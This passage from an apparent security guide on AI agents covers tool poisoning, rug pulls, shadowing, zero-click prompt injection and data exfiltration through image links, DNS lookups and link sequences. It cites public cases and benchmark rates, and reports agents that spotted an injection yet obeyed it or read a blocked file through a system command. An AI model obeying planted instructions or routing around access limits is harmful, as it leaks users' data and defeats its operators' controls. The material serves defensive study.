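The agent's report is a poor safeguard. In the experiment by Santos de Moura and colleagues, Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages, while OpenCode almost never did. Recognising the attack didn't reliably help either. Of the 18 sessions in which the agent identified the file as an attack in its reasoning, three produced insecure code where the run without the file had produced secure code, and two did the reverse. More written rules may not help much, since *Beyond the Payload* (2026) found that security rules mainly affected how often an agent warned the user and did little to stop attacks. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend that developers review instruction files as they review code and run security tests on what the agent writes.

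### Moving a rule into code

A model can break a written rule even when nobody is attacking it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a simulated shop whose system prompt allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to PayPal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there. A check that runs before the refund tool can enforce the same rule by comparing the requested destination with the order's payment record. The conversation can continue after the check blocks a refund. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a check blocked a refund to the wrong card, the agent explained why, and the customer accepted a refund to the gift card used for the purchase.

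*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compares stating whole policies in the prompt with enforcing them in code. A language model turns the written policy into rules once, in advance, and ordinary code then checks each tool call against them. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 66.3% of the agent's calls that changed an airline record broke the policy when it was only in the prompt, as did 30.8% in a retail setting. The code check reduced these figures to 2.6% and 6.9%. The agent used a fairly small model, and a stronger one would probably break fewer rules with the prompt alone. Under a more lenient reading of when the agent must ask for confirmation, the airline figure starts at 36.8% instead of 66.3%, but the improvement is still large.

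Code enforces a bad rule as strictly as a good one. In one case, the language model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two login tools. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 36.7% of the candidate airline rules and 13.2% of the retail ones for structural faults like this. Yu and colleagues also replayed rules over records of past conversations and, in a development test, found one that would have refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in runs where the agent had completed its task.

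Even a rule that works as intended can block legitimate work. In a banking test, the code check reduced the success rate of injected attacks from 46.5% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. One rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history, so the agent couldn't pay a bill whose account number appeared only on the bill. The invoice assistant would have the same problem with every new supplier, so the company would need a separate way to approve suppliers before the first payment.

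A policy should be enforced in code if a single breach would matter and software can detect it from the tool call and trusted records. The prompt can still mention the policy so that the agent doesn't keep proposing actions the code will block, but the company shouldn't rely on the model to obey it.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example, written in the permissions language Cedar, in which only a user named John may process refunds, and only of $500 or less. AWS checks each call outside the agent's code and takes the user's name from the signed-in account, so a customer can't pass the check by claiming to be John in the chat.

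The Cedar rule in the example permits amounts below 500, while the written policy also allows exactly $500. A test with an obviously excessive refund, such as the $750 one in another AWS example, wouldn't reveal the difference. The company needs to test amounts at and around the limit, along with cases that the policy's author may not have considered:

| Attempted refund | Written policy | Code with "less than 500" |
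|---|---|---|
| $499 by John | Allow | Allow |
| $500 by John | Allow | Refuse |
| $501 by John | Refuse | Refuse |
| $300 by another user | Refuse | Refuse |
| $300 by John, twice on one order | Unclear | Allow both |
| $300 by John, to a card not used for the order | Not covered | Allow |

The $500 case is a coding error, and the last two are gaps in the policy. Anyone who learns the limit from a leaked prompt may try splitting a large refund in two, so the company must decide whether the limit applies to each refund or to the whole order. If it applies to the order, the check must include earlier refunds on that order. A separate check must compare the refund's destination with the payment record.

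Code can't easily decide whether a customer's complaint is genuine, or whether the agent offered a replacement first. *PolicyGuard* (2026) has a second model check these conditions by reading the whole conversation, and the model blocks a change if a required step is missing. Yu and colleagues' own version of PolicyGuard made their simulations take 74% longer, and a second model can make mistakes too. If code enforces a $500 limit on the whole order, the company can let a model judge the complaint, since a wrong decision can't cost more than that.

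## Tool descriptions

The company writes its own system prompt, but an outside vendor wrote 14 of the 20 tool definitions in the invoice assistant's context. Every request includes those definitions along with the payment rules, so the vendor's text can influence a payment even when the task involves no chat or calendar tool.

### From the tool's author to the model

The developer of an MCP server writes a definition for each of its tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, gives the example of a weather tool. The tool's definition has a name, a one-line description and a schema, which lists the tool's parameters and the type of value each one accepts. The schema also contains explanatory text, such as "City name or zip code" beside the location parameter. A definition can also include annotations, optional hints about the tool's behaviour, such as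 whether it only reads data.

The harness requests the server's list of tools and puts their definitions in the context. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examined the code of eleven frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build a harness, and found that all eleven passed descriptions to the model without checking them. The model needs the descriptions to decide which tool suits a request, so it also reads those of tools it never calls. If the harness loads definitions on demand, the model reads fewer of them, but it still sees a tool's full description before using it.

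Users usually see less than the agent does. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs tested Cursor, a popular coding agent, and published the results in *MCP Security Notification*. Cursor asked the user to confirm each tool call, but the dialog showed only a simplified tool name. Even its extended view left out part of the data that the call would send. A user could approve a call without seeing the description that had prompted it or the file it would send from their machine.

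### Hidden instructions, later changes and interference

Invariant Labs coined the term "tool poisoning" for hidden instructions in a tool's description. In its demonstration, the description of a tool that appeared to add two numbers also included instructions for the agent to collect private files. The agent, Cursor, read the user's private login key and a configuration file that often holds credentials, then passed both to the tool as an argument.

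A server can change a tool's description after a reviewer has read and approved it, which security researchers call a "rug pull". The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a malicious server offered a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the second use. The new text led the agent to expose messages through a separate, trusted WhatsApp server.

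The WhatsApp case also involved "shadowing", in which one tool's text alters how the agent uses another. Invariant Labs showed this with a trusted email tool and an unrelated tool from a malicious server. Cursor sent every email to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent didn't need to call the malicious tool, so a log of tool calls could list only trusted tools. Similarly, a calendar tool's description could change the account number in a payment made by the invoice assistant.

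Microsoft warned in June 2026 that this pattern is hard to spot because each action looks legitimate. In its example, the company has approved the tool, the database query uses the analyst's permissions, and the outgoing call goes to an approved server. Microsoft compares a change to a tool's description with a change to the system prompt, since either can redirect the agent.

An agent can use the wrong tool even when no tool description contains a hidden command. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), which catalogues threats to MCP systems, cites research in which the wording of a tool's metadata made models favour that tool over trusted alternatives. The NSA also warns that when tools share a name, some clients resolve it unpredictably and may run the wrong tool.

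### How often models obey

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) is the first large test of tool poisoning on real MCP servers. It uses 353 tools from 45 servers in 1,348 cases, each pairing an ordinary request with a poisoned tool. The test places the poisoned tool's definition in the agent's prompt beside a server's real tools and records the model's next call. It counts an attack as a success only if the model uses one of the legitimate tools to do the harm.

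Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average and in 72.8% for the most vulnerable model, OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model explicitly refused in fewer than 3% of cases. The most successful type of attack, which worked 46.7% of the time, kept the user's chosen action but changed one of its arguments, such as an email's recipient. A reviewer who checks only which tools an agent called would therefore miss it.

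Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were often more vulnerable, apparently because they followed instructions better. That pattern no longer holds generally. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models with eleven frameworks and a plain connection to the model, using 45 attack scenarios. They connected each agent to a legitimate server and a malicious one, and planted a secret in its files. A separate server recorded any attempt to send data out. A selection of their results shows how widely models differ:

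| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted the attacks far better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of those it identified the prompt injection and still carried it out.

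The overall success rate was 22.9%, but the outside server received the planted secret in only about 2.8% of valid runs. The lower figure understates the danger because in 1,067 of the 2,113 successful attacks, the agent called a tool on the malicious server. The test only logged these calls, but a real attacker would have received whatever was in the arguments.

These rates don't transfer well between tests. DeepSeek-R1 failed in 70.9% of cases in MCPTox but 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well agents completed the same tasks without an attack, so a low rate could partly be due to a model seldom managing to call tools. They also drew their scenarios from published techniques, which may be in the newest models' training data.

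The choice of framework mattered less than the choice of model. Nine of the twelve configurations had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the exceptions had accidental causes. Pydantic AI and AG2 had lower rates, but neither inspected the tool descriptions. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it refused to register two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios before the model saw them. AG2's was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the model requested.

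Better models may not fix weaknesses in how tools enter the context. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied tools that web pages offer to agents. Newer models resisted some misleading descriptions better than older ones, but in two tests that exploited how tools are registered, the newer models still called the malicious tool in 94% and 100% of cases.

### What the tool list reveals and what a tool receives

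Anyone who obtained the invoice assistant's tool list would learn which ledger and payment systems the company uses. A private user's list might reveal that they use a glucose tracker or a dating service. The agent can leak the list by including it in a message or tool-call argument that an outsider receives.

Information also reaches a tool's owner through the arguments the agent passes. An MCP server doesn't automatically receive the agent's whole context, so what it receives in an ordinary call depends largely on the tool's parameters. A calendar tool with fields for a date, a time and a duration receives little else. If it also has a free-text field called "details", the agent may add the supplier's name, the amount owed and the reason for the meeting, even when no one is attacking it.

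The current Model Context Protocol specification lets a server mark a parameter with the label `x-mcp-header`. The client then copies the parameter's value into a header of the web request, where proxies and other network equipment can read it. The specification advises server developers not to mark passwords, keys or personal data this way. A reviewer can search the tool definitions for the label and check which values it exposes.

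### What MCP requires

The current revision, dated 28 July 2026, uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Most of the protections relevant here are recommendations.

| Subject | Rule | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | Clients treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Must |
| Changes to the tool list | The list may change over time, but not between connections or as a side effect of other requests | Must |
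| Approval | A person can refuse a tool call | Should |
| Visibility | The application shows which tools the model has, and shows the inputs before a call | Should |
| Notice of changes | A server that supports notices sends them to clients that have subscribed | Should |
| Duplicate names | A client that combines servers tells their tools apart, for example with a prefix | Should |

A malicious server can ignore the rules for servers. The server in the WhatsApp case, which changed its text after the second use, would be unlikely to announce the change. Clients can also cache the tool list for as long as the server suggests, but this only delays a new description.

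The Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules on tools don't require clients to pin descriptions (fix them at the approved version) or to ask for approval again when the descriptions change. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no such requirement among the July additions. A proposal to add pinning was still open on 1 May 2026, according to *ADR-004*, a design note from MCP Hangar, a project that decided to implement it early. Sharif's *MCPS* (2026), an individual internet draft that is not part of MCP, proposes signed tool definitions.

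Safety annotations are a weak basis for deciding which tool calls need approval, because many tools lack them and the server's own author writes the ones that exist. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, sampled 400 servers and found that 58.8% of their tools lacked these optional annotations.

Framework developers also don't take responsibility for checking descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library should pass on MCP information exactly as it receives it. The maintainers of MCP's software kit said that the host's review of tool calls protects against changed descriptions. Microsoft and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, treat a connected server as one the user has chosen to trust. That assumption is reasonable for a server run by the company that deploys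 the agent, but poor for a package installed from a public registry. In practice, the deploying company has to check the descriptions itself.

### Approving sources and pinning versions

A company can start by limiting who may supply tools. The NSA recommends choosing maintained projects, auditing their code where possible and running servers locally. It notes that many popular servers no longer have active maintainers. An internal registry of approved servers makes the limit on suppliers easier to enforce, but someone has to review each request, and employees may wait for tools they need. Approval covers only the version the reviewer examined.

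Pinning detects changes made after a tool is approved. The harness stores a hash of each approved definition, which is a short string that changes if even one character of the definition does. Whenever the harness fetches the tool list, it hashes each definition again and compares the result with the stored hash. If they differ, it withholds the tool until someone approves the new text. The hash should cover the whole definition, including parameter notes and annotations, because the model may read those too. Invariant Labs recommended pinning in 2025 and soon released a scanner that looks for changed descriptions. Yet *MCP-38* (2026), another catalogue of MCP threats, reported almost a year later that clients did not alert users when a definition changed.

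Hash checks regularly raise harmless alerts. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, a practitioner's account, explains that most of these come from ordinary software updates, which a hash can't distinguish from an attack. It suggests sending changes that coincide with a new version number to a re-approval queue instead of the security team. Someone must still review the queue, because an attacker can change the version number too.

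Pinning the description doesn't prevent the code behind it from changing. A server can keep the same text and start copying its inputs elsewhere. If the company runs the server itself, it can pin the software package as well, but if the vendor runs the server, the company has to rely on the vendor or limit what the tool receives.

### Showing and screening the text

Showing users the full description closes the gap that Invariant Labs found, but few would read it. The invoice assistant's 14 vendor definitions take up about 14,000 tokens, or very roughly 10,000 words. It would be better for one reviewer to read them before approval and then see only the changes after each update. The display should also reveal invisible characters, which can hide text from a person but not from the model.

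The clerk still needs to see the arguments of important calls, such as the recipient and account number of a payment. These checks matter more as agents move beyond looking things up. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis in which tools that change outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026. Asking people to confirm every call would be slow, and they may start approving calls without reading them.

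Automatic screening helps only as a first filter. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looked for commands, encoded text and unusual length. It caught fewer than half of their attack scenarios (20 of 45) and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. At that rate, a company with 20 tools would have one or two false alarms to check, which is manageable. Six of the nine wrongly flagged descriptions had a good reason to mention another tool. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that screening names and descriptions for suspicious wording did not reliably catch tools built to collect an agent's context.

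### Narrower parameters

Replacing free text with specific fields limits what a tool can receive, whatever its description contains. The calendar tool could accept a date, a duration and an attendee chosen from a list, and reject any other field. The company can't edit the vendor's schema, but it can write its own small tool that accepts only those fields and forwards them to the vendor's tool. The model then reads the company's description instead of the vendor's. However, a programmer has to maintain the new tool, and the agent can no longer add a useful note to a meeting.

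The company should also test that its harness enforces the schema. One of the rejected reports described a LangChain function that skipped schema checks for all MCP tools. LangChain replied that the function was working as intended.

Some tools need free text, such as the message in an email tool. A field restricted to a set format can also hold a wrong value, since an attacker's account number has the same format as a supplier's. For payments, the company still needs code that checks the account number against a trusted record.

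### Separating tools from different owners

One tool's description can't affect how an agent uses another tool if the two never share a context. The company could give the vendor's tools to a separate agent with no access to the ledger or the payment system. Running a tool's code in a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer, doesn't keep the contexts separate, because the tool's description still enters the shared context. According to the NSA, MCP doesn't separate them itself, so the company has to build the separation into the harness.

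Separation makes tasks that need both agents slower and more awkward. If the clerk wants to arrange a call about a disputed invoice, the main agent must send a request to the calendar agent, and anything in that request may reach the vendor. A request with only the supplier's name and a proposed time exposes little. The calendar agent's reply should follow a fixed format, such as a confirmed time or an error code, because a free-text reply could carry the vendor's instructions back to the agent that makes payments.

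## Retrieved documents and tool outputs

Agents read emails, web pages, calendar entries, support tickets, code issues and shared files as retrieved documents or tool outputs. Outsiders can often write to all of these, which makes them the easiest way for an attacker to reach most agents. A supplier needs only the company's email address to send text to the invoice assistant, while a vendor's tool descriptions reach it only after the company connects the vendor's server.

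Outside text can also pass through several systems before an agent reads it, which hides where it came from. Many companies connect their support mailbox to Jira, a system for tracking programmers' tasks, so that incoming emails automatically become tickets. Willison describes a 2025 demonstration by the security company Zenity showing that such a ticket could make Cursor leak an access token from a programmer's files. Cursor's makers called it a known issue and advised users to connect only servers that handle trusted content. Willison thinks this is hard because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of an agent.

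A person who reads the material before the agent does may not see the hostile instructions in it. Researchers at the browser company Brave put instructions in an image that were too faint for people to notice. Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, followed them when a user asked about a screenshot of the image. Ayush Paul built a web page that showed its hostile text only to Claude, so anyone checking it in an ordinary browser would have found nothing wrong.

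### Four stages from planted text to a leak

Suppose a supplier wants to know what the company pays its competitors and hides a request for those prices in an invoice. The leak then takes four stages:

1. Retrieval: the clerk asks for the next invoice, and the mail tool puts the whole email in the context.
2. Reading as instruction: the model treats the hidden request as something it should do.
3. Gathering: the assistant looks up the other suppliers' records, or copies them from an earlier search that is still in the context.
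4. Exit: the assistant sends the prices out, for example in a reply to the supplier.

The supplier does nothing more once the email arrives, and the clerk's ordinary request starts everything else. Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if the victim doesn't have to open the message or click on anything. An attacker who wants to cause a wrong payment rather than obtain information can skip the last two stages. The planted text can reappear in later sessions if the agent saves it to memory.

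Each fix acts at a particular stage:

| Stage | Fixes that act here | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Load mail only from approved senders; turn off automatic link previews; remove text that people can't see | The agent may need to read strangers' mail, and an attacker may take over an approved sender's account |
| Reading as instruction | Filters that look for injected instructions; role labels; training the model to resist | Each lowers the success rate without reducing it to zero |
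| Gathering | Narrower access to data; keeping private data out of any context that holds outsiders' text | The task may need both, or another tool may reach the same data |
| Exit | Blocking outside images and links; allowing only listed domains; having a person approve messages | A listed domain may store the data or pass it on |

Fixes at the second stage depend on a model's judgement, and the section on limiting a misled agent covers how often current models fail. Fixes at the other three stages can work even if the model obeys every planted instruction.

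A limit on what an agent can gather has to cover the data itself, because the agent can often reach the same data in more than one way. Willison cites a demonstration against Antigravity, Google's coding tool, which by default wouldn't open certain private files. Its model, Gemini, couldn't open a file of passwords and keys with its file-reading tools, and reasoned that it could print the contents with a system command instead.

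Willison argues that exit routes are generally the easiest element of the lethal trifecta to remove, but the public cases suggest that even these are hard to remove completely.

### Exit routes through links and images

When an application displays an image from the web, it requests the file from the image's address. If an agent has put a supplier's prices in that address, whoever runs the server receives the prices with the request, even if no image exists. A link can carry data in the same way, but the user has to click it. Zenity's *Zero Click Attacks When TTPs Resurface Across Platforms* traces the image technique to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on a Bing agent.

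Slack AI, an assistant built into the workplace chat service Slack, had the link version of this flaw in 2024. The security company PromptArmor showed that someone who posted in a public channel could make the assistant show another user a link containing a secret from that user's private channel. Slack released a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

Vendors usually respond by removing outside links from the agent's answers and restricting which domains the browser may load images from. The second measure is called a content security policy. Both rely on a list of safe destinations, and Willison has collected several cases in which a destination on the list wasn't safe:

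- Superhuman's email assistant could load images from Google's documents domain. That domain also hosts Google Forms, so an attacker's form could record the contents of dozens of private emails. Superhuman fixed it.
- Salesforce's Agentforce allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired. In a 2025 attack called ForcedLeak, researchers registered the domain themselves and received customers' details.
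- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, could contact Anthropic's own service. An attacker with an account there could have the agent upload the user's files to it.

Anthropic used a stricter rule for the tool that Claude uses to read web pages in ordinary chats. Claude couldn't compose its own addresses, which blocks the usual image and link attacks. It could visit only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from a page it had already fetched. Paul showed that the sequence of links Claude chose could carry information, and used it to recover a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

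### Five public cases

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the first case below and was written for Aim Security, which found the vulnerability. Invariant Labs reported the GitHub case, and Willison covers Copilot Cowork. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes SalesBleed. The details of ReLeak come from *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarizes a BleepingComputer article.

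| Case and product | What it exposed | Exit route | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | Anything in Copilot's context, including emails, files and chats | An image address, passed on by a Microsoft service | Microsoft had fixed it by June 2025 |
| GitHub's MCP server (2025) | Contents of private code repositories | A public pull request | No patch to the server alone could fix it; Invariant Labs advised one repository per session |
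| Microsoft Copilot Cowork (2026) | Files in the user's OneDrive | Images in an email to the user's own inbox | Willison mentions none |
| SalesBleed, Salesforce Agentforce (2026) | Customer records, including company names and deal sizes | Domain name lookups | Salesforce fixed it on 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (2026) | Work data, including confidential emails | An image address, a link to a saved file, or code | Microsoft fixed all three routes between 17 September and 15 November 2026 |

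Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their mailbox, OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. To exploit EchoLeak, an attacker only had to send the employee an email and wait for a question that caused Copilot to retrieve it. Aim found that one email could match questions on various topics.

Microsoft had defences at two of the four stages, and the email got past all of them. A filter for injected instructions missed the email because it read like an ordinary message to its recipient. Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers but missed some ways of writing them. The content security policy allowed images only from listed domains, but one of those domains hosted a Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Willison (2025) noted in June that it had been fixed.

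Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. In ordinary software, an email from outside the company cannot access the company's files, but Copilot could use its own access to follow the email's instructions. Ravia recommends software that detects such violations as the agent runs. Aim had a commercial interest in this advice because it was developing such a product, but the diagnosis also supports the simpler measure of keeping outside emails and internal files in separate contexts where the task permits.

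Invariant Labs tested an agent connected to GitHub's MCP server by planting an issue in a public project and having the agent review the project's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the user's private repositories and published some of their contents in the public project. Every tool worked as designed and used access that the user had granted. A company can limit the harm by giving the agent access only to the repository it is working on, though this is less convenient for programmers whose tasks span two repositories.

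Copilot Cowork could leak a user's files through an email to that same user, which it could send without asking for approval. When the user opened the message, it could load images from outside websites, and the image addresses could contain links to the user's OneDrive files. Those links worked without a sign-in, so the attacker could download the files. A list of the ways data can leak therefore has to include what other applications do with an agent's output.

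In **SalesBleed**, Zenity put instructions in a public web form that many companies use to add potential customers to their Salesforce records. The instructions took effect when an agent later processed the record, and the attacker never had to sign in. ForcedLeak had used the same form a year earlier, and Salesforce responded by correcting its list of domains and adding Trusted URLs, a control that removes links to untrusted sites. SalesBleed got around that control through domain name lookups. A computer must look up a website's address before contacting it, and the lookup itself can carry data to whoever runs the domain.

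**ReLeak.** A year after EchoLeak, Aim's research team, now part of Cato Networks, returned to Copilot and found three new attacks. Simonovich (2026) published them in *ReLeak* on 3 December. Each began with an email that the employee didn't have to open. In one, an image address carried the data out through Microsoft's search engine, Bing (Nexo Causal, *ReLeak*, 2026). In another, a sandbox's documented block on outgoing traffic failed. The team concluded that "too little progress has been made" (Faisal, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, 2026).

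After Microsoft and Salesforce each repaired the earlier flaw, researchers leaked data from both products again, starting from the same kind of email or web form. The repairs were worth making, but they left outsiders' text and private data together in the context. A company that uses such a product can't redesign it, but it can often reduce what the agent can retrieve. If an agent that processes new sales leads can't open existing customers' accounts, an attacker who finds another way to send data out will get much less.

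Rovo, Atlassian's workplace agent, has had problems similar to those at Microsoft and Salesforce. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a zero-click attack that leaked Jira tickets and internal documents despite the organisation's restrictions on web search. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another flaw, which Atlassian has fixed, that could be exploited with a single crafted link.

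### Leaks that the agent's answer does not show

In most of these cases, the user could receive a normal answer while the data leaked. Lan and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Silent Egress*, the test in which hostile link previews made an agent send out a secret from its context. Every run began with the same prompt to summarise a web page, and a separate server recorded any network request that reached the simulated attacker.

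The researchers placed hostile text in the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link. They also varied whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the text asked for the secret all at once or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, and the attacker's server received a request in 423 of the 480 runs. In another 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted that server, so the hostile text was almost certainly the cause. Because the agent's final answer nearly always looked harmless, a company that monitors only what its agent tells users would miss most of these leaks.

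Sending the secret in pieces made the attack less reliable but harder to detect. It succeeded in 185 of 240 runs, compared with 238 of 240 when the secret was sent all at once. The first request contained recognisable secret data in 26.3% of runs, down from 96.7%. Software that inspects each request separately may therefore miss a leak that would be obvious from several requests together.

Lan and colleagues then tested defences on one of the easiest attacks, with 30 runs for each:

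| Defence | Agent tried to contact the attacker | Request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| A rule in the system prompt against obeying web content | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| The rule and the tags | 57% | 57% |
| A list of allowed domains | 100% | 0% |
| Blocking suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Blocking words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
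| Blocking random-looking values | 0% | 0% |

The list of allowed domains gives the clearest result. The agent obeyed the hostile text every time, and the list stopped every request. The last two rows are harder to interpret. Those filters check a request after the model has written it, so they shouldn't affect how often the model tries to send one. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when a filter is active, but they don't explain how the model would know about the filter. Something else may have differed between those runs.

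The simple setup made the attack easy, but it also favoured the defences in one way, because the attacker's domain was obviously not on the allowed list. The attackers in EchoLeak and the Superhuman case used domains that were on it. The test covered only web requests, and a filter on those alone might not stop the lookups used in SalesBleed.

Lan and colleagues point out that most users can't tell whether a technical-looking request is legitimate, so asking the user to approve every web request would add little protection. The company should record outgoing traffic at the network level and compare it with what the task required, since the invoice assistant should rarely need to contact a website it hasn't used before.

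### What is known about criminal use

Researchers have repeatedly shown that planted text can make commercial products leak private data. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. There is much less public evidence that criminals have stolen data this way.

Researchers found all five flaws in the table. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak had affected no customers, and AIAIAI.FYI reports that Cato knows of no real attacks using ReLeak. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing injection tools aimed at AI agents. This shows that they intend to use the technique, but not how many attacks have succeeded.

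The lack of known victims is only weak evidence of safety. A victim of a silent leak sees a normal answer and has no reason to report anything. In EchoLeak, the attacker could stop Copilot from citing the malicious email as a source. Microsoft can search its own records for signs of an attack, but outsiders can't check how thorough such a search is. Criminals also may not have needed the technique, since stolen passwords and ordinary phishing still work.

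If the invoice assistant can leak the whole ledger, the company should fix that even if no criminal has yet attacked a similar assistant. Sending a malicious email costs almost nothing, and an attacker can send the same one to thousands of companies.

### Retrieval that ignores access rights

An ordinary question can also expose a private document, even without an attacker. Suppose the company lets the invoice assistant search its shared drive. A clerk asks why payments to a supplier have fallen, and the search returns a confidential memo about ending the contract. The clerk doesn't have permission to open the memo, but the assistant quotes it in its answer.

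This usually happens because the search doesn't use the clerk's access rights. Companies often make documents searchable by copying their text into a separate index, using an account that can read everything. If the index doesn't also copy the list of people who may read each document, every user can search every document. Even a copied list can be out of date, so an employee who loses access to a folder may still receive its contents through the assistant until the list is next updated.

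To prevent these leaks, ordinary software should check that the user currently has permission to read a document before any of its text enters the model's context. Instructing the model not to reveal confidential documents is a poor substitute, because the model has already received the text and may reveal it anyway.

Removing forbidden documents before the search picks its best matches gives better answers and better protection than removing them afterward, though it can slow the search, especially when access rules are complicated. Suppose the clerk may read only one of the five best matches. If the software removes the other four after the search picks them, the assistant has one document to work with, and someone could guess from the short list that others exist. If it removes forbidden documents first, the assistant gets the five best documents that the clerk may read.

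A document's access rights should also apply to anything the system makes from it. If a director asks about a memo and the system saves the answer for reuse, a clerk who isn't allowed to read the memo must not receive the saved answer. In a group chat, the software should check the access rights of everyone who can read the reply, because the person who asked may have more access than the others.

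Sometimes the search follows the access rights correctly, but the rights are too broad. Someone may have shared a salary file with the whole company years ago, and nobody noticed because nobody knew where to look. An assistant that searches every file its user can open may find it in seconds. The agent's developer can't fix this by changing the search, since the user is allowed to read the file. The company has to correct its sharing settings, preferably before connecting the assistant.

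A reviewer can test for the first problem with two accounts and a harmless document that only one of them may read. Both accounts ask the assistant the same question about the document. The reviewer then examines the captured requests as well as the answers, because the model may have received the document without mentioning it. The reviewer then removes the permitted account's access and repeats the question until the document stops appearing, which shows how long the index takes to reflect the change.

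## Passwords, keys and tokens

A leaked password can do more harm than a leaked memo because it can give an outsider access to everything it opens, rather than a single document. For this reason, the error message containing the ledger's database password ranked first among the items in the invoice assistant's context, even though nobody had chosen to put it there.

Agents use several kinds of credential besides passwords. An API key is a long string that a program sends with each request to an online service. The service uses the key to determine which account to charge and what to allow. A token serves much the same purpose but often expires within hours. Most keys and tokens work for anyone who holds them, from any computer.

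### How secrets get into the context

Developers themselves type in many of the secrets that agents are shown. *The New .env*, by the security company Radware, reports a scan of about 100,000 agent instruction files, such as GEMINI.md, in public GitHub projects. Radware confirmed about 100 real credentials for outside services and found about 300 less valuable ones, such as test passwords. At most 16% of the changes that added a secret showed signs of AI authorship, so people probably typed most of the secrets. Radware repeatedly saw troubleshooting notes that contrasted a placeholder with the author's own working key. The harness loads these files at the start of every session, so any key in them enters the context even when the task doesn't need it.

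Users also paste keys into the chat. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common and warns that the key then spreads through systems built to store and retrieve text.

Credentials also leak through printed output. Programmers often print a value to check that their code works and forget to remove the line. On an ordinary computer only the programmer sees the result, but an agent's harness copies it into the context. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. It found credential leaks in 520 of them, 437 careless and 83 malicious. Console logs, debug output and similar exposures made up 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the careless group (73.5%). The ledger's error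 message belongs in this category.

An agent may also read more of a configuration file than it needs. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reports that an AI coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected settings from across the computer and exposed live passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files, exposing production passwords and tokens for HR systems. Udinmwen adds that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings, so correcting the assistant in one session is a poor safeguard for the next. A tool that gives the agent one named setting, and no access to the rest of the file, would be more reliable.

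### Secrets in agent settings

Claude Code asks the user before it runs certain commands and offers the answer "Yes, and don't ask again". If the user chooses it, Claude Code saves the command in a settings file in the project, including any password or key in it. If the project is later made public, the file can become public too. The agent writes these commands, so a key in one of them was usually already in its context.

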